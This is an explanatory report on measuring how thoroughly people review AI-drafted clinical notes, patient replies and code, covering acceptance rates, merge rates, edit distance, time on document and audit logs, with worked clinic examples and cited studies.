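# Measuring how closely people check AI drafts: acceptance rates, edit distance, time on document and revision logs

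## What review depth is and what the software records

Many professionals now approve medical notes, letters, reports and code that an AI system drafted. In this report, an AI draft is text or code that an AI system wrote and a named person must approve before anyone uses it. The person who approves a draft is then responsible for it. Outsiders can hardly see how closely people check these drafts, so hospitals, software companies and researchers use the records that the software keeps while people work. From these records they measure the acceptance rate (how often a draft passes unchanged), the edit distance (how much of it the reviewer altered), the time on document (how long it stayed open) and the order of events in the revision log.

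### A note that needs a signature

Suppose a 61-year-old man visits a clinic about his blood pressure and a sore left knee. His physician records the visit on her phone, examines him and raises his dose of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, from 10 to 20 milligrams a day. When she stops recording, an AI scribe, a program that writes up consultations, processes the recording. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that shows who spoke, and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, condenses the transcript into a draft note. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text goes into the patient's electronic health record. With the scribe in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians usually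 had a draft to review less than a minute after they stopped recording.

The draft for this visit is 300 words long and reads well, but the instruction "continue lisinopril 10 mg" in its plan section is wrong.

The physician must now sign the note, which has no standing until she does. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, uses the term "drafting fiction" for the way official guidance treats machine output as provisional until a clinician reviews and authenticates it. Ontario's privacy commissioner, for one, wants the software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until somebody has reviewed it. The guidance mostly leaves open how the clinician should check the note and what would count as evidence that she did.

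People also approve AI drafts outside the consulting room. An AI system drafts a reply to a patient's message, and a nurse sends it. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs, proposes a change, and a developer approves it before it joins the main code.

Our physician can sign notes in several ways. In full review, she reads every draft in full before approving it. In spot-checking, she reads only some drafts, or parts of them, and approves the rest unread. She can also approve everything without reading any of it. Spot-checking can be reasonable if the drafts are nearly always right and mistakes are easy to fix, because reading every word may not be worth the time. Someone who relies on her notes would still like to know which of these she is doing, but she approves any single note with the same click in every case.

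### Coverage and detection rate

Review depth is how thoroughly a person checks drafts. It combines coverage (*c*), the share of drafts the reviewer reads in full, with the detection rate (*d*), the share of errors in those drafts that the reviewer notices.

One number is not enough to describe review depth, because two physicians can miss the same share of errors for different reasons. Suppose Dr Adams reads every second note in full and catches every error in the ones she reads, while Dr Baker reads every note but overlooks half of the errors. The share of errors caught is coverage (the share of notes read) times detection rate (the share of errors caught in those notes), so if the errors are spread evenly over the notes, both physicians miss half of them. But they need different remedies. Adams needs more time, or fewer notes to sign. Baker already reads everything, and might do better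 with the transcript open beside the draft, or with software that highlights the doses.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time AI saves, uses one quantity in place of these two. It treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding a defect rises with the minutes spent looking. That is reasonable for a single draft, but over a month of notes it hides the difference between Adams and Baker, who may well spend the same total time.

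The definition of coverage is strict. A physician who reads only the plan section of every note has a coverage of zero, although she would have had a good chance of spotting the wrong dose. Neither *c* nor *d* includes the errors she catches this way, which is a real loss but keeps the two numbers simple.

The detection rate also depends on the kind of error. The physician can see the wrong dose in the draft. But if the patient had also mentioned getting short of breath on the stairs and the scribe had left it out, the physician would have to remember the conversation to notice that anything was missing from a text that looks complete. O'Kane and colleagues describe omissions as hard to identify for this reason, and Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, make the same point about signed notes. A physician can therefore have a high detection rate for wrong numbers and a low one for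 missing symptoms.

The draft error rate, *e*, is the share of AI drafts that contain an error that matters. It does not depend on how carefully the reviewer checks them. An escaped error is an error in the draft that is still there after approval, such as the wrong "10 mg" dose if the physician signs the note without correcting it.

Logs contain none of these quantities, and better logging alone would not add them. Coverage, for example, depends on reading, which happens in the reader's head. The software records only that a window was open and that someone clicked "sign". A physician who read every word and one who took a phone call with the note on her screen can leave identical records.

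The detection rate is the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer catches, so calculating it requires knowing how many errors the draft contained. The software has no such count. To get one, an organisation must either put known mistakes into drafts on purpose or have a second person read them afterwards. Counting the errors caught is also difficult, because physicians edit for style too. One physician in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* felt that a note "shouldn’t read like a transcript". The log doesn't distinguish edits like these from corrections.

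### The events in the log

In *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022) review research that uses such records. They describe event logs as computer-generated files that track what happens in a record system, whether prompted by a user's click or by the system itself. They distinguish these from the narrower audit log, which tracks when users view, edit or print any part of a patient's record. The entries for our physician's note might look like this.

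| Event | What the software stores | Measure that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft created, 10:42:10 | The AI's text, 300 words | Edit distance (starting text) |
| Opened, 12:15:04 | Who opened it, and when | Time on document (start) |
| Scrolled, 12:15:12 | Movement to the end of the note | Active time |
| Edited, 12:15:31 | "sore knee" becomes "sore left knee" | Acceptance rate, active time |
| Approved, 12:15:49 | The signature and the final text, 301 words | Acceptance rate, edit distance (final text), time on document (end) |
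| Corrected, next day, 09:20:00 | "continue lisinopril 10 mg" becomes "increase lisinopril to 20 mg" | Revision log |

The acceptance rate is the number of drafts approved without any change, divided by the number approved. It can be calculated from the records of approvals and edits alone. This note does not count as accepted unchanged because the physician added a word.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, counted here in words, that turn the AI system's draft into the note the physician signed. Calculating it requires both texts, so researchers take care to keep the draft, which is lost if the system overwrites it with the signed note. The emergency department in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* collected the transcript, the AI's uncorrected note and the corrected note from the record.

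Other systems store counts. Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, keeps a table of the number of characters in each note and how they were entered, which separates AI-generated characters from typed ones. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) used this table. Some scribe vendors supply a measure related to edit distance, the percentage of the draft's words kept in the final note, and *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* uses it.

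The software calculates time on document by subtracting the opening time from the approval time, which gives 45 seconds. Similar measures are also used outside medicine. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) treats the time between a job applicant's click on an AI cover-letter tool and the submission of the application as editing time.

Active time is the part of those 45 seconds in which the software detects activity, and it depends heavily on how the analyst treats gaps. Rule and colleagues point out that after three minutes without a click, a clinician may be reading the note or may have stepped away. By their account, Epic counts only periods with less than five seconds between clicks or keystrokes, so almost none of the 45 seconds is active. Cerner, another supplier, counts actions less than 45 seconds apart, so all of it is active.

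Scrolling is the least dependable entry in the table. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* does not include it in its list of what an audit log tracks: who logged in, when and from where, and what they viewed, entered, changed or printed. Some software may record scrolling, but an organisation should check that its own does before planning a measure around it.

Only the last event in the table directly concerns an error that the review missed. The next morning a nurse notices that the note and the prescription disagree, and the physician corrects the note. O'Kane and colleagues advise dental practices to log errors that the clinician's review missed, along with the time each review took. But a correction appears only if someone notices the error. If the prescription had also been for 10 milligrams, the log would have ended at the signature and the note would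 have looked correct. Sorin and Klang describe how a wrong dose in one note can reappear in the next medication list, and how a later note, a referral or another AI tool can use an error as source material. They want studies to follow errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note to any later use by people and systems.

That kind of tracing requires something to compare the note with, ideally the recording or the transcript. O'Kane and colleagues report that retention of both varies by product, and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. There are good privacy reasons for deletion, but it means that a clinic may have an exact record of when its physician signed a note and no record that would show whether the note was accurate.

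### Why organisations rely on these records

Rule and colleagues mention two biases that would distort physicians' answers if a manager asked whether they read their notes. People tend to agree with whatever the question suggests (acquiescence), and they tend to give the answer that makes them look good (social desirability). Both should be strong in this case, because a physician who admits to signing notes unread admits to neglecting a professional duty. Some systems build the question into the note itself, but the answer is still a self-report. At the Stanford emergency department that Preiksaitis and colleagues studied, for example, the scribe came with an attestation section that documented the clinician's review.

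The manager could also have someone watch physicians review their notes. Direct observation gives rich detail, but Rule and colleagues point out that it is slow and expensive, and that people behave differently when watched. No clinic will pay for an observer at every signature, and a physician who is being watched will probably read the note even if she would otherwise have signed it unread.

Electronic health record systems already keep audit logs to protect patients' privacy. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* traces this requirement to the security rule under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Every certified record system in the United States must keep at least one log to support audits of who looked at which record, and the software fills it automatically and continuously for every user. A year's raw files from one institution can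 reach hundreds of gigabytes, but several suppliers now process them into weekly or monthly figures and show these to administrators on a dashboard. A hospital with such a dashboard can measure review at almost no extra cost.

The logs' designers wanted to know whether a given employee had opened a given patient's file, and a log entry is enough to establish that. The specification never required the logs to record whether the employee then read the file.

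### A thing and a sign of it

A shop can count its customers by putting someone at the door, or estimate the number from its receipts. In most weeks, customers and receipts rise and fall together. But receipts also fall when more people browse without buying, and the receipts alone don't show whether fewer people came in or fewer of them bought.

The measures computed from review software are all indirect signs of reading. Edits, minutes and scrolling tend to go with reading, because people who read a draft usually take time and sometimes change things. But these measures can also change for other reasons. For example, edits to an AI scribe's notes become rarer if the physician stops reading them or if the scribe improves.

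Lijo gives an example in which two analysts each receive an AI-drafted brief with figures from three companies' filings. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures, and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst did better if judged by time alone, but Lijo points out that the clock doesn't record what each analyst accomplished in that time.

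Rule and colleagues say that a log-based measure should have criterion, content and construct validity. Criterion validity means that its values match those from a trusted method such as direct observation. Content validity means that it includes all the relevant activity, and construct validity means that it relates to the idea it is supposed to capture. Time on document could have high criterion validity as a measure of how long a note was open. If the log recorded 45 seconds, an observer with a stopwatch would get the same figure. That agreement would not give it construct validity as a measure of review depth.

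In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction for people who supervise coding agents. Perceived oversight is how carefully the person believes she checked, behavioural oversight is what she visibly did, and effective oversight is whether she found and fixed the defect. Our physician might have rated her own review of the knee highly. The software logged her open, scroll and edit to the second, but the dose was still wrong when she signed.

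## Acceptance rates: how many drafts pass unchanged

The acceptance rate is the easiest of these measures to compute, but published figures often measure something other than the share of drafts approved unchanged. Two definitions applied to the same pilot can give results that differ almost sevenfold.

### What counts as accepting a draft

Suppose a patient asks through her clinic's online portal whether she can take ibuprofen with her new blood-pressure tablets, and an AI system drafts a reply. A nurse clicks a button to start from the draft, cuts a paragraph of pleasantries, adds a line about the patient's kidneys and sends it.

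Accepting a draft can mean opening it as a starting point, approving it with or without edits, or approving it unchanged. A nurse who opens a draft, edits it and then approves it has accepted it under the first two definitions but not the third. Some researchers, mostly in software, also check a few minutes later whether the accepted text is still there.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, reviewed 23 studies of drafted replies to patients that don't share a definition of acceptance. In a pilot across four specialties, Afshar and colleagues reported that clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, but only 2.6% with minimal or no edits. If both figures cover the same drafts, about 15% of the drafts that clinicians used went out nearly as the AI wrote them. Yan and colleagues asked physicians to send, edit or reject each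 draft, and counted both sending and editing as acceptance. At a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, 58% of replies began from the draft, but only 25% kept more than a tenth of it.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending. If a hospital reports that its staff "use" 20% of the drafts, they probably edited most of that 20%, so the figure is not the share of replies that went out unread.

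A physician who uses an AI scribe needs a signed note for every visit and already has a draft, so it matters little that she starts from it. The share of notes she leaves entirely unedited is more informative. Physicians at UC Davis left some of their notes unedited.

The strict and loose definitions give similar results when reviewers seldom edit. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, built an agent that gathers evidence of what medical researchers achieved after a career grant, such as patents or clinical guidelines, and drafts a sentence on each impact. Two staff members at the University of Illinois Chicago separately marked 507 findings as accept, edit or reject. Both accepted or edited 81.7% of the findings, and both accepted 75% unchanged.

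The 81.7% also depends on the rule that a finding counts only if both reviewers kept it. Only one reviewer kept another 62 findings, so at least one reviewer kept 94%. The rule makes sense for judging the agent because it gives a cautious figure. But an organisation with one reviewer per draft, which is the usual arrangement, would report between 82% and 94%, depending on the reviewer. The two reviewers had the same instructions and opened the source of every finding before deciding, but they agreed only moderately on what was usable. Some of the variation in acceptance rates therefore comes from people's standards and has little to do with how carefully they read.

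### Which drafts go into the denominator

For *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Soumik Mandal, Oded Nov and colleagues used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. For each message, the professionals could start from the AI draft, start from a blank reply or use their usual reply window. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the study covered more than 55,000 messages, and the professionals chose "Start with Draft" 19.4% of the times they saw a draft.

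The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The 19.4% presumably refers only to answered messages, since otherwise nearly every reply would have begun from a draft and the researchers would hardly have called use low. On that assumption, staff sent 20 replies for every 100 drafts, and about four of those replies began from the draft. The hospital could then report a use rate of 19% of replies or 4% of drafts.

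The other 96 drafts are not evidence of careful checking either. Many patient messages need no answer, and some need only a short reply that is quicker to type than to find in a draft. The New York researchers found that staff preferred short, readable and informative drafts. Physicians leaned towards concise, neutral ones, while support staff were more open to a warm tone. A nurse may ignore a draft because she spotted an error in it or because she found it wordy.

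### From acceptance to escaped errors

The link between acceptance and errors is easier to work out when somebody has to approve every draft, as with clinic notes. To simplify, we can assume that wrong drafts are equally common among those the reviewer reads and those she doesn't, and that each has one error. We can also assume that she notices errors only in drafts she reads in full, corrects every error she notices, and leaves correct drafts unchanged.

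A share *e* of the drafts contain an error. She reads a share *c* of those, and notices a share *d* of the errors in the ones she reads. So she edits *c* × *e* × *d* of all drafts, and the rest pass unchanged:

acceptance = 1 − *c* × *e* × *d*

The escaped errors are the wrong drafts minus the ones she corrected, again as a share of all drafts:

escaped errors = *e* − *c* × *e* × *d* = *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

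Suppose the Elm Street and Harbour clinics each sign 2,000 AI-drafted notes a month. Elm Street's scribe makes errors in only 5% of its drafts, or 100 notes. The physicians there read every note and correct every error, so they edit 100 notes and sign 1,900 unchanged. Their acceptance rate is 95%, and no errors remain in the signed notes.

Harbour's scribe is worse, with errors in 20% of drafts, or 400 notes. Its physicians are busy and read only 31.25% of the notes in full, including 125 of those with errors. They notice 80% of the errors in those 125 notes, or 100. They too edit 100 notes and sign 1,900 unchanged, for an acceptance rate of 95%, but 300 notes, or 15% of all they sign, go into patients' records with an error.

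A manager with only the acceptance rates would think the two clinics were alike. What she is missing is the draft error rate, and if she had it she wouldn't need *c* or *d* to work out the damage. Under these assumptions every unchanged draft is either sound or an escaped error, and the sound ones make up 1 − *e* of the total, so:

escaped errors = acceptance − (1 − *e*)

If reviewers leave correct drafts unchanged, the share of drafts accepted with errors is the acceptance rate minus the share of drafts that were correct. For Harbour that is 95% − 80% = 15%, and for Elm Street it is 95% − 95% = 0. This doesn't explain why Harbour's errors escape, because Dr Adams, who skips half the notes, and Dr Baker, who overlooks half the errors, have the same acceptance rate at any draft error rate.

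Real reviewers also change drafts that have nothing wrong with them. Let *f* be the share of sound drafts that the reviewer edits for style. Then:

acceptance = 1 − *c* × *e* × *d* − *f* × (1 − *e*)

If physicians at both clinics reword a fifth of their sound drafts, the escaped errors stay the same, because rewording a sound note doesn't correct a wrong one. The other figures change as follows.

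| Clinic | *e* | *c* | *d* | *f* | Acceptance | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Street | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Harbour | 20% | 31.25% | 80% | 0% | 95% | 15% |
| Elm Street, with style edits | 5% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 76% | 0% |
| Harbour, with style edits | 20% | 31.25% | 80% | 20% | 79% | 15% |

Harbour's acceptance rate fell from 95% to 79%, but just as many wrong notes went out, so a hospital that took a low rate as a sign of careful review would have been falsely reassured. The formula also leaves out reviewers who reword a wrong draft without noticing the error, like the physician who changed "sore knee" to "sore left knee" and signed the wrong dose. Such edits lower the acceptance rate further without correcting the error.

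### Better drafts, same reviewers

The formula also shows how much the acceptance rate rises when only the scribe improves. A physician who reads every draft and catches every error would accept 80% of drafts when 20% are wrong, and 95% when 5% are wrong.

In the New York study, use of the drafts similarly rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the prompts, the standing instructions that the AI system follows when it writes a reply. The rise was clearest among physicians. This rate measures how often staff started from the draft, so the formula above doesn't apply to it directly, but an administrator could easily have taken the rise for growing complacency. The evidence that the new prompts caused the rise isn't conclusive, because the study was observational and staff were also getting used to the tool over those ten months.

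Other pilots in the review by Hu and colleagues had mixed results. Yan and colleagues saw physicians accept significantly more drafts after several rounds of prompt changes. In Afshar and colleagues' pilot, new prompts brought fewer "thumbs down" ratings from clinicians but no change in how many drafts they used. Use later rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that had added 17 nurses, so a rate can double because the sample changes.

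### Code suggestions

Software companies have measured acceptance for longer than hospitals have. They usually count suggestions, which are a few words or lines of code that appear in grey ahead of the cursor. The developer inserts a suggestion with a single key. Nobody signs it, and the developer keeps working on the code afterwards.

The best-known early figures come from researchers at GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) combined a survey of 2,047 Copilot users with four weeks of their logs. It defined the acceptance rate as the share of displayed suggestions that the developer accepted, and found a rate of 27%. For the average user, Copilot identified about 13,100 points where a suggestion might fit and displayed 1,872 suggestions. The user accepted 504, or 4% of the 13,100 opportunities,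 and 241 of the accepted suggestions were still unchanged ten minutes later.

Ziegler and colleagues also measured persistence, the share of accepted suggestions still in the code after a set time. On average, 64% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. If suggestions with small changes (an edit distance under 33%) are included, 76% survived the ten minutes. Persistence measures review depth better than the acceptance rate alone, because developers often insert a suggestion first and check it afterwards. But it becomes less informative the longer the researcher waits, because more changes happen for reasons unrelated to the suggestion. Ziegler and colleagues point out that accepted code at some point becomes part of the program.

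Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in acceptance rate, their preferred metric. If Copilot split each suggestion in half and offered the halves one after the other, one acceptance would probably become two and the rate would go up, without helping anyone. They also imagine a developer whose faulty tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident. The rate also varies slightly with the time of week. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends, a difference the researchers traced mostly to who was coding at those times.

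The 27% figure is out of date, because Copilot in 2022 ran on a version of GPT-3. Later evidence is more about what else affects the acceptance rate than about how much suggestions have improved. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter added to a coding assistant at the researchers' own centre. The filter used typing speed, pauses and similar signals to predict whether the developer would accept a suggestion, and stopped the assistant from making one if acceptance was unlikely. Acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, while requests to the language model fell by about 35%.

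Some of that rise comes from dividing by fewer suggestions. If the filter had removed 35 of every 100 suggestions, all of which developers would have rejected, the rate would have risen from 18.4% to about 28%. The rest of the rise must have another cause, perhaps better timing, or perhaps chance, since only nine developers used the tool regularly.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analyzed 66,329 logged suggestions from a large technology company. A disproportionate share of the accepted suggestions came from people and projects that had accepted many before. They then trained a small model to predict, before a suggestion appeared on screen, whether the developer would accept it. The model was right 92% of the time on a data set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. Its most important inputs were the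 version of the editing software and the developer's past acceptance rate.

This makes it hard to judge from acceptance rates how carefully people check drafts. If a developer's habits predict her decision that well, a high rate may reflect those habits more than the code she was shown. It doesn't necessarily mean she is careless, since someone who works on routine code will reasonably accept more.

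### Merged code

Coding agents deliver larger pieces of work as pull requests, bundles of proposed changes that somebody merges into the main code or closes without merging. The merge rate, the share that get merged, is closest to "approved with or without edits", because a reviewer can ask for changes before merging.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Developers merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% and had left 6.9% open when the researchers collected the data. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) breaks down the same number of pull requests by agent, from 82.6% merged for OpenAI's Codex to 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot. Codex wrote almost two thirds of them, and without it the overall rate falls to 51%. Developers merged 84% of changes to documentation, compared with 55% of changes meant to make a program faster.

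Open pull requests raise the same difficulty as unanswered patient messages. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), Copilot had proposed 1,993 bug fixes. Developers had merged 845, closed 713 without merging them, and not yet decided on 435. Copilot's merge rate is 42% if the undecided fixes are counted and 54% if they are left out.

Comparisons with human-written code vary even more. LinearB's *AI in software development* reports that teams merged 32.7% of AI pull requests within 30 days, against 84.4% of those that developers wrote without substantial AI help. This is vendor data, since LinearB sells software for measuring engineering teams, though the sample covers 8.1 million pull requests. LinearB's explanations include unclear ownership of agents' work and the frequent use of agents for low-priority tasks.

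*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that change the configuration files for servers, networks and access rights. Some were "silent" agent pull requests, which a developer or a bot submitted with traces of a coding agent but no disclosure of one. Projects merged 87.4% of these, more than the 78.9% they merged of pull requests from people.

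Within the same project, though, the merge rate for silent agents' pull requests was 4.0 percentage points lower than for people's, after adjusting for size, tool and date. The overall comparison doesn't show this gap because silent agents turn up in projects that merge most pull requests. People's pull requests had a merge rate of 86.2% in projects that also received silent agent work and 75.6% elsewhere. When the pull request disclosed the agent, the gap within the same project was 10.4 points.

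Acceptance seems to depend heavily on who submits the work. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, fitted statistical models to 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of the outcome for both human and agent work. In Barrak and colleagues' data, projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's pull requests when a developer pushed the agent's work and 70.3% when the agent opened the pull request itself.

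Review depth depends most on whether anyone other than the submitter looked at the draft. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agent and human pull requests in the same projects and finds that a third party approved 35% of the agents' and 53% of the humans'. Once approved, they were merged at nearly the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for humans. The paper also notes that where the person running the agent can merge its work, as with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, projects accept the agent's fixes like a maintainer's own work. In that case, a merge records one person's decision about code they had requested.

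Some merges are also too fast for much reading. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), developers merged 57% of agents' performance changes and 65% of people's. The median time to merge was 0.03 hours (under two minutes) for agents' changes and 2.65 hours for people's. Developers may have checked the agents' code in their editors before the pull request existed, but the merge rate doesn't show whether they did.

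A pull request can go unmerged without anyone having found a fault in it. Barrak and colleagues estimate that maintainers explicitly rejected only 2.8% of the silent-agent pull requests that were closed without merging, and 6.4% of the disclosed ones. Most had no clear reason for closure, and others had been replaced by a newer version.

Trends over time are just as ambiguous. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares merge rates across quarters and interprets the pattern as progressive adaptation, in which teams learn to write better prompts and to judge the agents' code. That is plausible, but merge rates would also rise if teams stopped checking the code.

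### When the rate is informative

The acceptance rate becomes useful once the organisation knows the draft error rate from another source, such as a second reading of a sample. If second readers find errors in 10% of a clinic's drafts, physicians who caught every error would leave at most 90% of drafts unchanged. If 97% are unchanged, at least 7% of the notes went out with errors.

This minimum holds under much weaker assumptions than the formulas. At most 1 − *e* of the drafts can be both sound and unchanged, so if a physician accepts a larger share unchanged, at least the excess must contain errors, however she reads or edits for style. If she corrects the errors she notices, the share of drafts she edits also limits how many errors she can have caught. Harbour's physicians edited 5% of their notes while 20% were wrong, so they caught the errors in at most a quarter of the wrong notes.

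The result is only as accurate as the estimate of *e*. If second readers checked 200 of Harbour's drafts and found 40 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14.5% to 25.5%, which puts the escaped errors between 9.5% and 20.5%. That range is wide, but even the low end is alarming. At Elm Street, 10 wrong drafts in 200 would be compatible with anything from no escaped errors to about 3%. Second readers can also miss errors, which would make the estimates of both *e* and escaped errors too low.

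An acceptance rate below the limit does not show that reviewers are catching errors. Harbour, with its style edits, accepted 79% of drafts unchanged when 80% were sound, yet 15% still went out with errors.

Outside medicine, Barrak and colleagues come closest to an independent error rate. They ran an automatic detector for "sustainability smells", configuration choices that may waste computing resources, such as keeping logs forever, on 2,645 matched pairs of agent and human pull requests. It flagged 10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of the humans'. In the pairs where the projects merged both, it flagged 8.9% and 8.8%, so merging filtered out few of these choices from either agents or humans. Some may have been deliberate, since whether such a choice is wasteful depends on the project, and a reviewer who noticed one and thought it was fine would have merged it.

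## Edit distance: how much of the draft was changed

The acceptance rate is the same whether a physician fixes one word or rewrites the whole note, because in neither case was the draft approved unchanged. Edit distance separates the two cases by counting the changes. It is a good measure of how far the signed text is from the draft, but a much weaker measure of how thoroughly the physician reviewed the draft, mainly because the mistakes that matter most in a note are often one word long.

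### Counting the changes in one sentence

The standard edit distance is named after Vladimir Levenshtein, a Soviet mathematician who described it in 1965 while working on error-correcting codes. The distance can be counted in characters or words. For example, the morning after the visit, our physician had to change "continue lisinopril 10 mg" in the draft to "increase lisinopril to 20 mg".

An editor could turn a four-word draft into a five-word final text by deleting all four words and typing five new ones, which makes nine edits. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of edits needed, and a program finds it by filling in a grid. Each cell holds the fewest edits that turn the draft up to that row into the final text up to that column.

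| | (nothing) | increase | lisinopril | to | 20 | mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| continue | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| lisinopril | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| mg | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The top row and the left column are easy to fill in, since turning nothing into three words takes three insertions and turning three words into nothing takes three deletions. The program works out every other cell from its neighbours. A step down deletes a word of the draft and a step to the right inserts a word of the final text, and each adds one edit. A diagonal step adds no edits if the two words are the same, and one edit, a substitution, if they differ. The program tries all three steps and keeps the lowest total.

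Replacing "continue" with "increase" therefore puts a 1 in that cell. "Lisinopril" appears in both texts, so the next diagonal step leaves the count at 1. Inserting "to" raises it to 2, replacing "10" with "20" raises it to 3, and "mg" matches, so the count stays at 3. The bottom right cell holds the total of three edits.

The same procedure works on characters. Turning "continue" into "increase" takes seven changes, "to" and its space take three, and changing the 1 to a 2 takes one, so the character distance is 11. Counting characters gives long words more weight, though a word's length rarely reflects its importance. Abbreviating "hypertension" to "HTN" takes 12 changes, while turning "mg" into "mcg" takes one and cuts a dose by a factor of a thousand.

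Some programs instead use the Myers algorithm, which is also used in tools that compare two versions of a file. It looks for the shortest list of insertions and deletions that turn the draft into the final text, so a replaced word counts as one deletion and one insertion. Many tools then display the pair as a single replacement, so one supplier can count a correction as one edit while another counts it as two.

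### Dividing by length

Three edits are a lot in a four-word sentence but very few in a 300-word note, so most organisations divide the count by the length of the text, though they differ on which version of the text to use. The scribe vendor in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the study of the pilot at UC Davis Health in California, divides the number of words added, deleted and substituted by the number of words in the final note. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study of hospital-stay summaries, counts edited characters and divides by the length of the original or the edited text, whichever is longer. The lisinopril sentence changed by 60% on the UC Davis method and by 39% on the other.

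Dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer text keeps the result between 0 and 100%, but dividing by the length of the final text can push it above 100%. Suppose a physician cuts a 300-word draft to 120 words without adding any. She has made 180 edits, and 180 divided by 120 is 150%. The vendor reports the percentage "retained", which is 100% minus this figure, so it would be minus 50% for a note in which every remaining word is the AI system's. The percentage retained is negative whenever someone cuts more than half of a draft and adds little. The highest edit percentage reported for any single note at UC Davis is 100.0%, perhaps because the vendor caps the figure there.

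The UC Davis study describes its results as the percentage of AI-generated words that physicians changed, but additions also raise the score. A physician who keeps all 300 words of a draft and adds 100 of her own gets a score of 25% without changing any of the AI-generated words.

Levenshtein's method also has no operation for moving text. If a physician moves a paragraph from the top of the note to the bottom, each word counts twice, once as a deletion and once as an insertion. The translation edit rate, which Matthew Snover, Bonnie Dorr and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds an operation called a shift. Moving a run of neighbouring words counts as one edit, however long the run is and however far it moves. The rate is the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts divided by the length of the reference text, which for a clinic is the signed note. Finding the best set of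 shifts would take too long, so the software approximates it.

### Where the method comes from

The translation edit rate comes from research on machine translation. Human translators have long corrected machine output, which they call post-editing, and researchers realised they could grade the machine by the amount of correction. In the most careful version, an editor who knows what the sentence should mean makes the fewest changes needed to make the output fluent and correct. The grade is the distance between the output and the editor's version.

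This works because the procedure fixes how the human behaves. The editor reads every sentence, corrects everything that is wrong and leaves the rest alone, so a low score can only mean that the translation was good. A hospital that uses edit distance to judge its physicians is instead trying to infer the human's behavior from the score. That would require the drafts to be equally good and the physicians to make only the necessary changes, and neither is true in a clinic.

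Hans Krings, a German scholar of translation post-editing, distinguished temporal effort (the time it takes), technical effort (the deletions, insertions and moves) and cognitive effort (the thinking needed to find the problem and decide what to do). Edit distance measures only the net result of the technical effort. If a physician types a sentence and then deletes it, that work adds nothing to the edit distance.

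Two other scores from the same field compare texts by their overlap. BLEU, from 2002, measures the share of one- to four-word sequences in a machine translation that also occur in a human reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short. ROUGE, from 2004, scores summaries, usually by the share of the reference's words or sequences that the summary contains. In the lisinopril example, the two versions share only the words "lisinopril" and "mg", which are two of the draft's four words and two of the corrected sentence's five. They share no pair of neighbouring words.

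A newer group of scores compares meaning. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, then matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. It should therefore rate "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as close, although they are three edits apart by word-level Levenshtein distance. This is useful for discounting changes of style, but it probably also discounts important changes, such as "5 mg" to "50 mg", because the two doses appear in similar contexts and so get similar numbers.

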